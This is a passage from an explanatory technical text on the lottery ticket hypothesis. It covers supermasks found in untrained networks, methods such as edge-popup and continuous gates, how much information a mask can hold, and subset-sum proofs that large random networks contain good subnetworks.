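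The method searched untrained ResNet-20 and VGG-16 networks for masks with low loss. Shuffling these masks within layers or redrawing the weights lowered the subnetworks' accuracy, most of all in very sparse networks. A mask can therefore be suited to its particular random weights before any training.

This doesn't show that these networks contain winning tickets at initialization. The advantage was clearest at sparsities where all the pruned networks were much less accurate than the dense network. With 1.44% of weights remaining, a version of the method that first trains ResNet-20 for 7.5 epochs reached 80.3% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for IMP with rewinding and 70.2% for SynFlow. Dense ResNet-20 normally reaches about 92%.

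### Differences between architectures

How much the proportions matter also depends on the kind of network. Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, ran the shuffling and reinitialization tests on three image classifiers and on Bayesian versions of them. In a Bayesian network, each weight is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single number, which helps the network estimate how uncertain its answers are. They pruned the weights with the smallest |μ|/σ over 20 rounds, until about 1.2% remained, and reset the remaining weights to their initial values each round.

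The original tickets did best in every case. In the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and VGG-11, tickets with fresh starting weights or a mask shuffled within layers came close to them. Shuffling the mask across the whole network, or giving each layer the same share of weights, removed the ticket's advantage. Fresh starting weights did slightly less harm than a shuffled mask, which suggests that the exact connections mattered a little more than the exact starting values.

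ViT-tiny, a small transformer that classifies images, was different. Its tickets did well with their original mask and weights, but changing either lowered accuracy considerably. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers have useful assumptions about images built in, while a transformer has to learn them from the data. They trained ViT-tiny only on CIFAR-10, whereas such models are normally trained first on much larger image collections, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. Their error bars come from repeated predictions by the same trained network rather than repeated training runs, so the small differences between the convolutional networks' tickets are less certain than the large ones in ViT-tiny.

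They then transferred tickets from ordinary networks to Bayesian ones, copying the mask and using the weights as the means of the Bayesian weight distributions. For ResNet and VGG, the transferred tickets were about as accurate as tickets found by Bayesian training, but for ViT-tiny they were less accurate than the original tickets. So in the convolutional networks, a ticket can still work after a considerable change in how the network represents and learns its weights.

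### Features instead of weights

Bebchuk and Shavit argue that neither the mask nor the weights best describe what a ticket preserves. In their small logical-formula networks, a first layer mixes the inputs before they reach the hidden units. A hidden unit's response to one original input therefore depends on many weights, and deleting one weight changes the unit's response to many inputs.

Suppose the first layer turns two inputs, a and b, into a + b and a − b, and a hidden unit gives these the weights 0.6 and −0.7. Its total is

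0.6(a + b) − 0.7(a − b) = −0.1a + 1.3b

A unit that detects "a and b" should respond positively to both inputs, but this one responds slightly negatively to a. Pruning the second weight changes the total to 0.6a + 0.6b, so the unit responds correctly to both without any training. In one of Bebchuk and Shavit's runs, masking the initial weights in this way raised accuracy to 85.6% before the subnetwork was trained.

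Bebchuk and Shavit therefore define a ticket as a set of locations. Each location pairs a hidden unit with a clause of the formula that the unit is already close to detecting. A mask is one way to produce these locations from the initial weights, and different masks may produce the same locations.

To see what a good mask adds, they compared masks chosen from a trained dense network with random masks of the same size. Both kept half of the weights between the mixing layer and 32 hidden units. Trained from their initial weights, the subnetworks reached 76.7% accuracy with the chosen masks and 73.6% with the random ones, compared with 77.1% for the dense network. Immediately after masking, about 37% of locations had at most one wrong response with either kind of mask, but the chosen masks had them in more useful places. Of the locations that would become working detectors, 69% already had at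 most one wrong response with a chosen mask, compared with 55% with a random one.

Subnetworks recovered more of the dense network's detectors when a match could be on any unit than when it had to be on the same unit, because detectors can move to other units during retraining. Some masks that overlapped less with the dense network's mask also trained to higher accuracy, so comparing masks weight by weight can miss that two subnetworks compute the same thing.

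On this account, the initial weights still matter because the near-detectors come from particular combinations of weights and mask. When Bebchuk and Shavit drew fresh weights, the dense network's mask lost part of its advantage. One guess is that ResNet-20 tolerated moderate noise but not shuffling for the same reason, since a little noise would leave most partly formed features intact while shuffling would break them up. Bebchuk and Shavit could read the features directly because they knew the formula and the mixing layer, and they don't claim that the same patterns occur in larger networks.

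## How can a mask alone make an untrained network work?

Deleting a weight changes what a network computes, even when the other weights stay the same. Suppose a unit has two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and random weights that give y = 0.8a − 1.1b. The unit outputs "yes" when y > 0, and we want it to do so exactly when a is 1. When a and b are both 1, y is −0.3 and the output is wrong. If we delete the second weight, y = 0.8a and every output is right. We haven't trained either weight, but we had to know which one to delete.

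Supermasks do the same for whole networks. In Bebchuk and Shavit's logical-formula networks, masking created many new clause detectors, so accuracy jumped before any weight changed.

### Masks taken from a trained copy

Zhou and colleagues discovered supermasks in 2019 with an ordinary magnitude-pruning mask, then looked for simple rules that work better. The best rule uses a trained copy of the network and keeps the weights that end up large with their original sign. If training takes a weight from 0.1 to 0.9, the untrained value at least pushes the next unit in the right direction. The rule deletes a weight that goes from −0.1 to 0.9 because its untrained value pushes the wrong way.

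With this rule, untrained networks reached about 80% accuracy on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing on either dataset. Zhou and colleagues then kept only the signs of the surviving weights and made their sizes constant, as in their sign experiments. Accuracy rose to 86% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that a constant size keeps a weight from contributing too little when it started at 0.1 but should have grown to 0.9.

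### Learning the mask directly

These rules still need a trained copy of the network, so Zhou and colleagues froze the random weights and trained the mask instead. They gave each weight a probability of being kept, sampled a mask from those probabilities at each step, and adjusted the probabilities with SGD.

They also tried rescaling, which multiplies a layer's weights by the number of weights in the layer divided by the number kept. If the mask keeps half of the weights, the survivors double in size, which makes up for the smaller sums. These are their best results with constant-size weights (test accuracy in %):

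| Network | Mask from a rule | Learned mask | Learned mask with rescaling | Trained weights, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet (MNIST) | 86.3 | 96.4 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Conv-2 (CIFAR-10) | 37.4 | 66.3 | 66.0 | 69.2 |
| Conv-4 (CIFAR-10) | 39.7 | 66.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Conv-6 (CIFAR-10) | 41.0 | 65.4 | 76.5 | 78.3 |

On MNIST, learning a mask worked as well as training the weights. On CIFAR-10, the best masks came within two or three points.

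### Edge-popup

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, suspected that sampling was limiting these results. A large network has so many possible masks that training will probably never sample the same one twice, which makes the gradient estimates unstable. Their algorithm, edge-popup, removes the sampling. It freezes each weight w_uv, which connects unit u to unit v, and gives it a score s_uv. Each training step then works as follows:

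1. In each layer, keep the k% of weights with the highest scores. Set h(s_uv) = 1 for these weights and 0 for the rest.
2. Run the network on a batch of examples. Unit v receives the input I_v = Σ w_uv Z_u h(s_uv), where Z_u is the output of unit u and the sum runs over all units u in the previous layer.
3. Compute ∂L/∂I_v, which measures how the loss would change if the input to unit v rose slightly.
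4. Update every score, including those of deleted weights, by s_uv ← s_uv − α (∂L/∂I_v) w_uv Z_u, where α is the learning rate.

The update formula relies on an approximation. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the true gradient with respect to the score is zero and SGD cannot use it to update the score. The straight-through estimator instead treats h(s) as s when computing gradients. The derivative of I_v with respect to s_uv is then w_uv Z_u, which gives the formula in step 4.

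A connection adds w_uv Z_u to unit v's input, or would if the mask kept it. When a higher input would lower the loss, ∂L/∂I_v is negative, so the scores of connections with positive contributions rise and the scores of those with negative contributions fall. If a deleted weight would consistently lower the loss, its score keeps rising until it re-enters the subnetwork, or "pops up".

Suppose a layer has a single unit and may keep only one of two connections, i and j. Let ∂L/∂I_v = −0.5 and α = 0.1:

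| Connection | Contribution to the input | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| j | −0.3 | 0.51 | 0.495 |

Connection i replaces j. The unit's input rises by 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7, so the loss changes by about −0.5 × 0.7 = −0.35.

Ramanujan and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Write g for ∂L/∂I_v. Connection i can overtake j only if its score rises by more than j's does, which means that

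−αg·w_i Z_i > −αg·w_j Z_j, and therefore g(w_i Z_i − w_j Z_j) < 0

The left side of the second inequality approximates the change in loss caused by the swap. The swap therefore lowers the loss on that batch if the loss is smooth enough for the approximation to hold.

That condition is restrictive because a swap replaces one whole weight with another, so a lower learning rate makes swaps rarer but not smaller. The proof also assumes that only one layer changes at a time, though in practice several can. The proof shows why the update is sensible, but not that edge-popup will find the best mask. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* warns that the straight-through estimator can bias the search and slow it down.

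### Results on ImageNet

Ramanujan and colleagues applied edge-popup to three large residual networks, keeping 30% of the weights. They also froze everything else, including the first and last layers and the settings that normalize each layer's outputs. They either drew the random weights from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) or set them to constants with random signs.

| Random network | Weights kept | Accuracy, Gaussian weights | Accuracy, constant-size weights |
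|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.6 million | 61.71% | 68.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 13 million | 66.15% | 72.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 20.6 million | 67.95% | 73.3% |

Wide ResNet-50 is a version of ResNet-50 with more channels. Its masked, untrained version reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights. This supports Ramanujan and colleagues' conjecture that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork as accurate as a trained network of the subnetwork's size. But the subnetwork is less accurate than the full Wide ResNet-50, which reaches 78.1% when all 69 million of its weights are trained.

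### Width, sparsity and the random weights

Wider networks gave better subnetworks. On CIFAR-10, a sufficiently wide random Conv-6 with 50% of its weights kept performed as well as the same network with all its weights trained. Keeping the same percentage of weights in a wider network also gives a larger subnetwork, so Ramanujan and colleagues repeated the comparison with the number of kept weights fixed. Accuracy still rose with width, so having more weights to choose from helps by itself. Later proofs show that a wide enough random network must contain a good subnetwork.

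Ramanujan and colleagues tried values of k from 10% to 90% on CIFAR-10, and those between 30% and 70% worked best. Too few weights remain near 0% to do the task, while the mask deletes almost nothing near 100%, so the network's outputs are random again. They point out that the number of possible masks is largest at 50%, but this can't fully explain the pattern, because 30% did better than 50% on ImageNet.

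The weight distribution also mattered. Weights of constant size beat Gaussian ones by more than five points in all three ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell sharply with a narrower Gaussian or a uniform distribution. Deleting weights shrinks the sums that reach the next layer, so Ramanujan and colleagues tried multiplying the spread of the weights by √(1/k), where k is the fraction of weights kept. At k = 0.3, this makes the weights about 1.8 times as large. The scaling helped considerably on ImageNet but made no visible difference on CIFAR-10.

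Scale matters in transformers too. In *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) used their existence proof for attention layers to derive a new way of drawing the starting weights, which produced better subnetworks in their experiments.

### How much can a mask store?

We can put a limit on how much information a mask holds by counting the possible masks. If a mask keeps a fraction k of n weights, the number of bits needed to specify it is about

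log₂ C(n, kn) ≈ n[−k log₂ k − (1 − k) log₂(1 − k)]

where C(n, kn) is the number of ways to choose kn weights out of n. For k = 0.3, the expression in square brackets is about 0.88 bits per weight. Wide ResNet-50 has 69 million weights, so its mask can hold about 61 million bits, or 7.6 megabytes. The trained ResNet-34 takes up about 87 megabytes at the usual 32 bits per weight, though much of that precision is probably unnecessary.

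The 7.6 megabytes are an upper limit on how much information a mask can hold about the training images, and a mask may hold less. A random mask of the same size takes as many bits to write down but contains nothing about the images. The mutual information between the mask m and the training data D, written I(m; D), measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, argue that a mask learned from data is a set of binary parameters. Up to logarithmic factors, their "effective parameter count" is the number of weights kept plus I(m; D). They developed this count for networks whose remaining weights are then trained, to explain why masks chosen before training do so much worse than IMP's.

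For a supermask, the accounting is simpler. The program draws the random weights W without looking at the data, so I(W; D) = 0. The mask and the weights together determine the finished network, and the information they hold about the data is

I(m, W; D) = I(W; D) + I(m; D | W) = I(m; D | W) ≤ 0.88n bits

So whatever the finished network has learned from the images is in the mask, apart from any small contribution from the researchers' own choices, such as k. The mask is useless without the particular weights it was fitted to, because it only records positions. Zhou and colleagues noted that saving the mask and the random seed that generated the weights is enough to store the whole network.

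In *Parameter-Efficient Masking Networks*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) show that the weights need little variety. They filled an entire network with copies of one short list of random numbers and learned a mask for each layer with edge-popup's method. They tried lists of different lengths in a vision transformer and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until the list had only about one ten-thousandth as many numbers as the largest layer had weights. If that layer had 250,000 weights, a list of 250 numbers would still be long enough for the whole network.

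### What "untrained" means

A supermasked network's weights are therefore untrained, but the network has still been trained, because edge-popup is a form of training whose result must be a list of zeros and ones. Ramanujan and colleagues ran it on labelled images for 100 epochs, as in their ordinary training runs. In Wide ResNet-50, it adjusted a score for each of 69 million weights, then discarded the scores and kept only the mask.

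A good subnetwork exists among the random weights, but finding it took a full training run, and nothing in these experiments suggests that ordinary weight training would settle on the same one. This weakens the support that Alex Flint saw in supermasks for the idea that SGD strengthens a subnetwork that is already fairly good. Different masks can also make the same random weights perform different tasks, so the weights alone don't favour any particular task.

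Supermasks also violate what Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity, the condition that adding parts to a working subnetwork never stops it working. Restoring all the weights that a supermask deleted returns the network to chance accuracy. The subnetwork can do the task alone, but it can't be the mechanism behind the dense random network's performance, because the dense network can't do the task.

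### More than two choices per weight

An ordinary mask either keeps a weight or sets it to zero. *Signing the Supermask* (2022) adds a third option, flipping the weight's sign, which raises the mask's capacity to at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per weight. The resulting masks matched or outperformed earlier supermasks while keeping very few weights.

Aladago and Torresani (2021), in *Slot Machines*, went further by keeping every connection and choosing its weight from K fixed random values. Each value has a score, and the network uses the value with the highest score. Training updates the scores with the same straight-through rule as in edge-popup. With K = 8, the choice holds up to 3 bits of information per connection.

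LeNet reached 97.0% accuracy on MNIST with two values to choose from per connection and 98.2% with eight. On CIFAR-10, Conv-6 with eight values per connection did better than the same network with trained weights. VGG-19 reached 91.7%, compared with 92.6% for trained weights, and then training the selected values raised its accuracy to 92.1%.

In one variant, Aladago and Torresani fixed one of the values at zero. With K = 2, each connection then either keeps its one random weight or is removed, as in an ordinary supermask without a fixed k. Conv-6 kept 51% of its weights and reached 76% accuracy, compared with 83% when both values were random. But edge-popup reached 88.1% on Conv-6 with only one random value per connection, so the number of choices can't be the only factor. Aladago and Torresani drew their values from a uniform distribution, which had also worked badly with edge-popup.

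Their results support two of Ramanujan and colleagues' findings. When they sampled values in proportion to their scores instead of taking the highest-scoring ones, the best accuracy on Conv-6 fell from 88.4% to 81.7%, so sampling does seem to hurt. The selected values also tended to be large, which may be why constant-size weights work well in supermasks, since none of them are close to zero.

The sizes of individual weights may hardly matter. Diffenderfer and Kailkhura (2021), in *Multi-Prize Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, masked random networks and restricted both the weights and the units' outputs to two values. One of these networks reached 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

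### Searching without a fixed k

Edge-popup needs a value of k for each layer, and a bad choice can greatly reduce accuracy. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) tested many combinations of these values in a network with three hidden layers on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4%.

They propose adding dummy scores to each layer, one for every real score but attached to no weight, and keeping the top half of all the scores. In a layer with four weights and four dummies, the four highest scores may belong to anywhere from none to all of the real weights, so the search can determine how many weights each layer keeps. To get very sparse masks, they kept less than half of the scores, using one setting for the whole network.

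Double-scoring gave stable results from run to run, but its accuracy advantage is less clear. It reached 82.7% accuracy with about 19% of the weights, while edge-popup reached 77.7% with 10%. When both kept 10%, double-scoring reached 78.0%, almost the same as edge-popup. Its main benefit is avoiding a search over separate values of k.

Another approach replaces each 0-or-1 mask entry with a gate that can be partly open. The gate changes smoothly, so SGD can use its true gradient instead of the straight-through estimator. Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, set each mask entry to 1/(1 + e^(−βs)), where s is adjustable and β grows during training. As β grows from 1 to 20, a gate with s = 0.5 goes from 62% open to almost fully open, while one with s = −0.5 goes from 38% open to almost shut. A penalty on open gates encourages sparsity.

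*Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) tests this method on a frozen random network with six convolutional layers. The masked network reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 25% or fewer of the weights remaining. Zhou and colleagues' sampling method found no competitive masks when fewer than half of the weights remained.

Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, add noise to the gates:

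z = max(0, min(1, μ + ε))

Here μ is adjustable and ε is fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise sometimes reopens a gate that has almost closed, which helps prevent a weight from being discarded too early. The penalty is proportional to the expected number of gates that are at least partly open. After training, the noise is removed and only the weights with μ > 0 remain.

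| Random network | Task | Weights remaining | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | MNIST | 55% | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 83.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 9.5% | 88% |
| ViT-base (transformer) | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 76% |
| Swin-T (transformer) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 80% |

These masks are very sparse for such large networks, and they extend supermasks to image transformers. But Tsayag and Lindenbaum understate the accuracy loss when they call it minimal. They report 87.26% for a fully trained Swin-T, about seven points higher than their masked version. Their Lenet result is also below the 98% that Zhou and colleagues reached in 2019.

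Tsayag and Lindenbaum's comparison with edge-popup is also doubtful. They credit edge-popup with 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using half of Wide ResNet-50's weights, but Ramanujan and colleagues used that network only for ImageNet and ran their CIFAR-10 experiments on much smaller ones. Tsayag and Lindenbaum also believe that theirs is the first fully differentiable search for such subnetworks, but Savarese and colleagues' gates had already been tested on frozen random weights.

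### Good without training, or good to train?

A mask that works on untrained weights isn't necessarily the best mask for training them. Christopherson and colleagues measured the accuracy of masked networks on FashionMNIST before and after weight training, aiming to keep about 10% of the weights. Masks from SNIP and GraSP gave about 10% accuracy before training, which is chance level, but more than 83% afterward. The double-scoring subnetwork rose only from 82.5% to 83.4%. The highest final accuracy, 84.4%, came from a method that learned its mask while training the weights.

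*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* similarly describes edge-popup's subnetworks as unresponsive to further training. A supermask can therefore hold a nearly complete solution without making the weights a better starting point for training. The FashionMNIST results are weak evidence for this, though, because the trained subnetworks all finished within about a point of one another, and the double-scoring mask kept more weights than the others.

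## Why must a large random network contain a good subnetwork?

Supermask experiments found good subnetworks in particular random networks, but they couldn't show whether other random networks contain them too. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof that a large enough random network almost certainly contains a subnetwork that closely approximates any given smaller network, without any weight training. This claim is called the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, though several versions of it have now been proved.

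### The theorem

The version of the theorem in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SUBSETSUM* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) involves two ReLU networks. The target network f, which may or may not be trained, has l layers with at most d units each. The random network g has 2l layers, with weights drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Applying a mask m to g gives the subnetwork gₘ.

We choose an error ε that we can tolerate and a probability of failure δ. The odd-numbered layers of g need a width of at least

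C · d · log(d²l / min(ε, δ))

where C is a fixed constant. The other layers need only d units. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the random weights are such that every target f has a mask m for which

‖f(x) − gₘ(x)‖ < ε for every input x of length at most 1

The theorem limits the length of the inputs because doubling the input to a ReLU network of this kind doubles its output, and so doubles any error. It also assumes that no layer of the target makes a vector longer, which stops small errors from growing as they pass through the network.

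The error here is the difference between the subnetwork's outputs and the target's, not a loss of accuracy. The two networks can assign an input to different classes only if the target's two highest class scores are within 2ε of each other.

### Adding up random numbers

The basic step in the proof is to approximate one target weight, say 0.60, with random weights that we can delete but not change. The simplest method is to keep drawing random numbers until one is close enough. A number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 has a 1% chance of landing within 0.01 of 0.60, so this takes about 100 draws on average. Getting within 0.001 would take about 1,000. Malach and colleagues' proof works roughly this way, using a pair of random hidden units for each target weight.

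Pensia and colleagues instead keep several random weights and let the next unit add them up. Suppose the random numbers are

0.81, −0.22, 0.35, 0.26, −0.47, −0.68

None of them is within 0.2 of the target, but three sums come within 0.01:

- 0.81 − 0.22 = 0.59
- 0.35 + 0.26 = 0.61
- 0.81 + 0.26 − 0.47 = 0.60

The first two sums have no numbers in common. The six numbers have 64 subsets, and no other subset has a sum this close to 0.60. Not every target can be matched this accurately. For 0.30, the closest sum is 0.27.

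Each extra number doubles the number of subsets, so 20 numbers have more than a million. In 1998, the computer scientist George Lueker proved that about C log(1/ε) random numbers, where C is a constant, are enough for every target between −1 and 1 to be within ε of some subset's sum, with probability at least 1 − ε.

Da Cunha, D'Amore and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Random Subset Sum Problem*, give a simpler proof that shows where the logarithm comes from. Let vₜ be the share of the interval from −1 to 1 that the first t numbers can reach to within ε. When a new number X arrives, we can reach a target z if we could already reach either z or z − X. The reachable region therefore gains a copy of itself, shifted by X. Part of the copy may fall outside the interval or overlap the old region, but the expected share after the next number is still at least

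vₜ[1 + ¼(1 − vₜ)]

Each new random number increases the reachable share of the interval by at least an eighth on average until half the interval is reachable. After that, each new number shrinks the unreachable share by at least an eighth on average. Because these changes are proportional, it takes only about log(1/ε) numbers to go from a tiny reachable share to nearly all of the interval. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore takes a fixed number of extra random numbers rather than ten times as many.

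### From a sum to a network

To use these sums in a network, the proof replaces each layer of the target with two random layers. A single target connection multiplies its input x by w. In the random network, x reaches the output through a group of hidden units. Hidden unit i has an input weight aᵢ and an output weight bᵢ, so without ReLU it would contribute aᵢbᵢx. We could then keep a set of units whose products aᵢbᵢ add up to about w.

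With ReLU, a hidden unit with a positive input weight outputs 0 whenever x is negative. Pensia and colleagues get around this, as Malach and colleagues had done, with the identity

wx = ReLU(wx) − ReLU(−wx)

Units with positive input weights deal with positive x, and units with negative input weights deal with negative x. The products in each of these two groups must add up to about w. For w = 0.60, we can use the first two sums from the example:

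| Hidden unit | Input weight | Output weight | Product | Contribution at x = 0.5 | Contribution at x = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.55 | −0.22 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 0.35 | 0 | −0.175 |
| 4 | −0.65 | −0.4 | 0.26 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Total | | | | 0.295 | −0.305 |
| Target, 0.60x | | | | 0.30 | −0.30 |

Pensia and colleagues show that Lueker's result still applies to products of two uniform random numbers, even though these products aren't uniform. It also applies if the random weights are drawn from a normal distribution.

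To imitate a whole layer, the mask gives each input its own group of hidden units and cuts their connections to the other inputs. All units in the next layer can share these groups, because each has its own connections to them and can keep a different subset. The required width therefore grows roughly in proportion to d, the number of inputs, instead of d², the number of weights. The weights' errors add up, so each weight must be approximated much more accurately than the network as a whole, but this requires little extra width.

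### How wide must the random network be?

Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, reached a logarithmic bound by a different method at about the same time. They built each target weight from pieces of decreasing size, much like a binary number. To make small pieces common enough, they drew the random weights from a distribution with many values near zero. They suspected that uniform weights would also work, and Pensia and colleagues proved that they do.

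The three proofs all use a random network twice as deep as the target, but they need very different widths:

| Proof | Width needed, ignoring constants | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | d⁵l²/ε², times logarithmic factors | uniform |
| Orseau and colleagues | d² log(dl/ε) | concentrated near zero |
| Pensia and colleagues | d log(dl/ε) | uniform, bell curve and others |

Orseau and colleagues compare their bound with the one from the first proof, by Malach and colleagues, for a target with ten layers of 100 units and with ε and δ both set to 0.01. The earlier bound is 2 × 10¹⁵ hidden units per target weight, and the new one is 630. If the target's layers can also make vectors longer, the new bound rises to 2,450.

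Pensia and colleagues also proved that, for two-layer networks, the width can't be much smaller than their theorem requires. They did this by counting masks. A network with n random weights has 2ⁿ masks, so it has at most 2ⁿ different subnetworks. It needs about (1/2ε)^(d²) subnetworks to have one within ε of every allowed d-by-d layer, so n must be at least about d² log₂(1/2ε). When ε is 0.01, that is 5.6 random weights per target weight. As with supermasks, each mask entry holds at most one bit, so it takes several entries to specify one weight precisely.

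### Other architectures

Later proofs cover convolutional and residual networks, and some need only one more layer than the target instead of twice as many layers. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) considers weights stored with limited precision, as they are on a real computer. If the weights of both networks can take only a fixed set of evenly spaced values, the subnetwork can reproduce the target exactly.

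The attention layers of transformers needed a new argument. An attention layer multiplies one word's vector by a query matrix and another's by a key matrix, and combines the results into a score for how strongly the first word should draw on the second. Pruning a single random matrix can't produce an arbitrary target matrix, so the proof can't work by approximating the query and key matrices separately.

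Otsuka and colleagues solved this by noting that the score depends only on the product of the two matrices. The random query and key matrices can act as the two random layers that imitate this product. The same method works for the two matrices that determine what information is passed on. For H attention heads and input vectors of length d, the random attention layer needs a hidden dimension of order d log(Hd^(3/2)/ε), but no extra layers. They extended the proof to whole transformers without normalization layers, though most language models have such layers. In their experiments, the error fell exponentially as the hidden dimension grew.

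These efficient constructions depend on deleting individual weights. Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026), in *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, proved that if we can only delete whole units from a random two-layer network, it needs at least on the order of 1/ε hidden units to imitate even a single ReLU unit to within an error of ε. If we can delete individual weights, on the order of log(1/ε) is enough. Each hidden unit has a kink where its output starts to rise from zero. A good subnetwork must have one kink in nearly the right place, and all the others must cancel out.

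The gap may be smaller for other kinds of structured pruning. Da Cunha, d'Amore and Natale (2023) proved in *Polynomially Overparameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* that a polynomial amount of extra width is enough for convolutional networks when the mask removes whole filters and regular blocks of weights. But much of the research on circuits masks whole units, and for such masks the theorems give less reason to expect a random network to contain a good subnetwork.

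### How sparse is the subnetwork?

In Malach and colleagues' proof, the subnetwork has about as many weights as the target, which is a tiny fraction of an enormous random network. Pensia and colleagues need a far smaller random network, but their subnetwork keeps a constant fraction of it, so it isn't very sparse. Natale, Ferré and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied the cases in between by requiring each sum to use exactly k of the n random numbers. For a given target, they proved that such a sum exists with at least a fixed probability if

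n ≥ c · log₂(k/ε) / H(k/n)

H(p) is the same limit as for supermasks, the number of bits per weight that a mask can store when it keeps a fraction p of the weights. A sparser mask stores fewer bits per weight, so the random network must be larger to make up for it. When all the layers have the same width, the size required is roughly proportional to 1/H(p). If we set the size needed at 50% of weights remaining to 1, the trade-off is:

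| Weights remaining | Size of random network | Size of subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 12.4 | 0.12 |

Keeping 1% of the random network's weights instead of 50% makes the subnetwork about four times smaller, but the random network has to be about twelve times larger. Natale and colleagues also proved a nearly matching lower bound on the random network's size, so a better proof couldn't reduce it by much.

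### Why the subnetwork is hard to find

Finding a subset with a given sum is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves it quickly for every long list of numbers. This matters little here because the lists are short. With 21 random numbers, a computer has only about two million subsets to check.

Pensia and colleagues trained a two-layer network on MNIST and then replaced each of its 397,000 weights with a sum of numbers chosen from about 21 random ones. The new network matched the original's accuracy of 97.19%. The calculation took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

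Kumar and colleagues solved enough of these problems for a network the size of ResNet-50 in about 33 minutes on an ordinary processor. They used 8-bit weights, which probably explains much of the speed. When the numbers are integers in a limited range, a program can keep a list of reachable sums instead of trying every subset.

Both calculations start from known target weights, and Pensia and colleagues had to find theirs by ordinary training. Without a target, we have to search for a mask that performs well on the data. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no efficient method can always find the best mask. A large enough random three-layer network contains a close imitation of every small two-layer network. A method that always found its best mask would therefore do about as well as the best small two-layer network, and finding such a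 network is known to be hard for some data. Orseau and colleagues similarly conclude that "pruning is as hard as learning" from an extreme case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

These are worst-case results, and real images may be much easier. Edge-popup finds good masks in practice. Christopherson and colleagues consider it settled that good subnetworks exist, and see finding them as the main remaining problem. Their double-scoring method takes about as much computation as ordinary training. But Natale and colleagues point out that no efficient method has been proved to find good subnetworks reliably. They also cite experiments by Fischer and Burkholz, who planted sparse subnetworks in large random networks to test search methods. The results suggest that very sparse solutions usually exist for common tasks, but current methods have trouble finding them.

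### Useful and useless targets

In Pensia and colleagues' theorem, a single random network contains a subnetwork approximating each target network of the right size. The proof uses no training data, and the target doesn't have to be good at any task. The same random network can contain one subnetwork that recognizes handwritten digits, another that gets nearly all of them wrong, and a third that imitates a network trained on random labels. The existence of a good subnetwork at initialization is therefore no evidence that training will use it, since the same reasoning would imply that training uses the useless ones too.

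A random network can also contain different solutions to the same task. If Lubana and colleagues' two kinds of image classifier, one relying on the box and the other on the picture, both meet the theorem's conditions, a large enough random network contains subnetworks that closely approximate both. The theorem gives no reason to expect training to favour one over the other.

Even a single target network can have many masks. In Natale and colleagues' analysis, the average number of suitable subsets is the number of subsets of size k multiplied by the chance that a given subset has the right sum. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten numbers from twenty, and on average about 750 would have sums within 0.01 of 0.60. The subset for each target weight can be chosen separately, so the numbers of choices multiply. If each of 1,000 target weights had three suitable subsets, as 0.60 did in the example,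 there would be 3¹⁰⁰⁰ masks that imitate the same target network.

Orseau and colleagues think their result supports the idea that SGD may work largely by pruning, driving unneeded weights to zero until a winning ticket remains. But the theorem describes what masks can do with random weights before training, so we can't use it to determine whether training works that way, which mechanism a trained network uses, or whether the network has only one.

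## How many working subnetworks does one network contain?

The existence proofs allow for an enormous number of working masks in a random network, but experiments find only a few at a time. Two masks support different conclusions depending on which weights they share. If both work on the same trained weights, the trained network contains two working subnetworks, as interchangeable mechanisms would require. If they share only their initial weights, one starting point can lead to more than one good sparse network, but the dense network trained from that point might still rely on just one of them. If the initial weights also differ, a unit in one network may not correspond to the unit with the same number in the other.

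### What overlap would chance predict?

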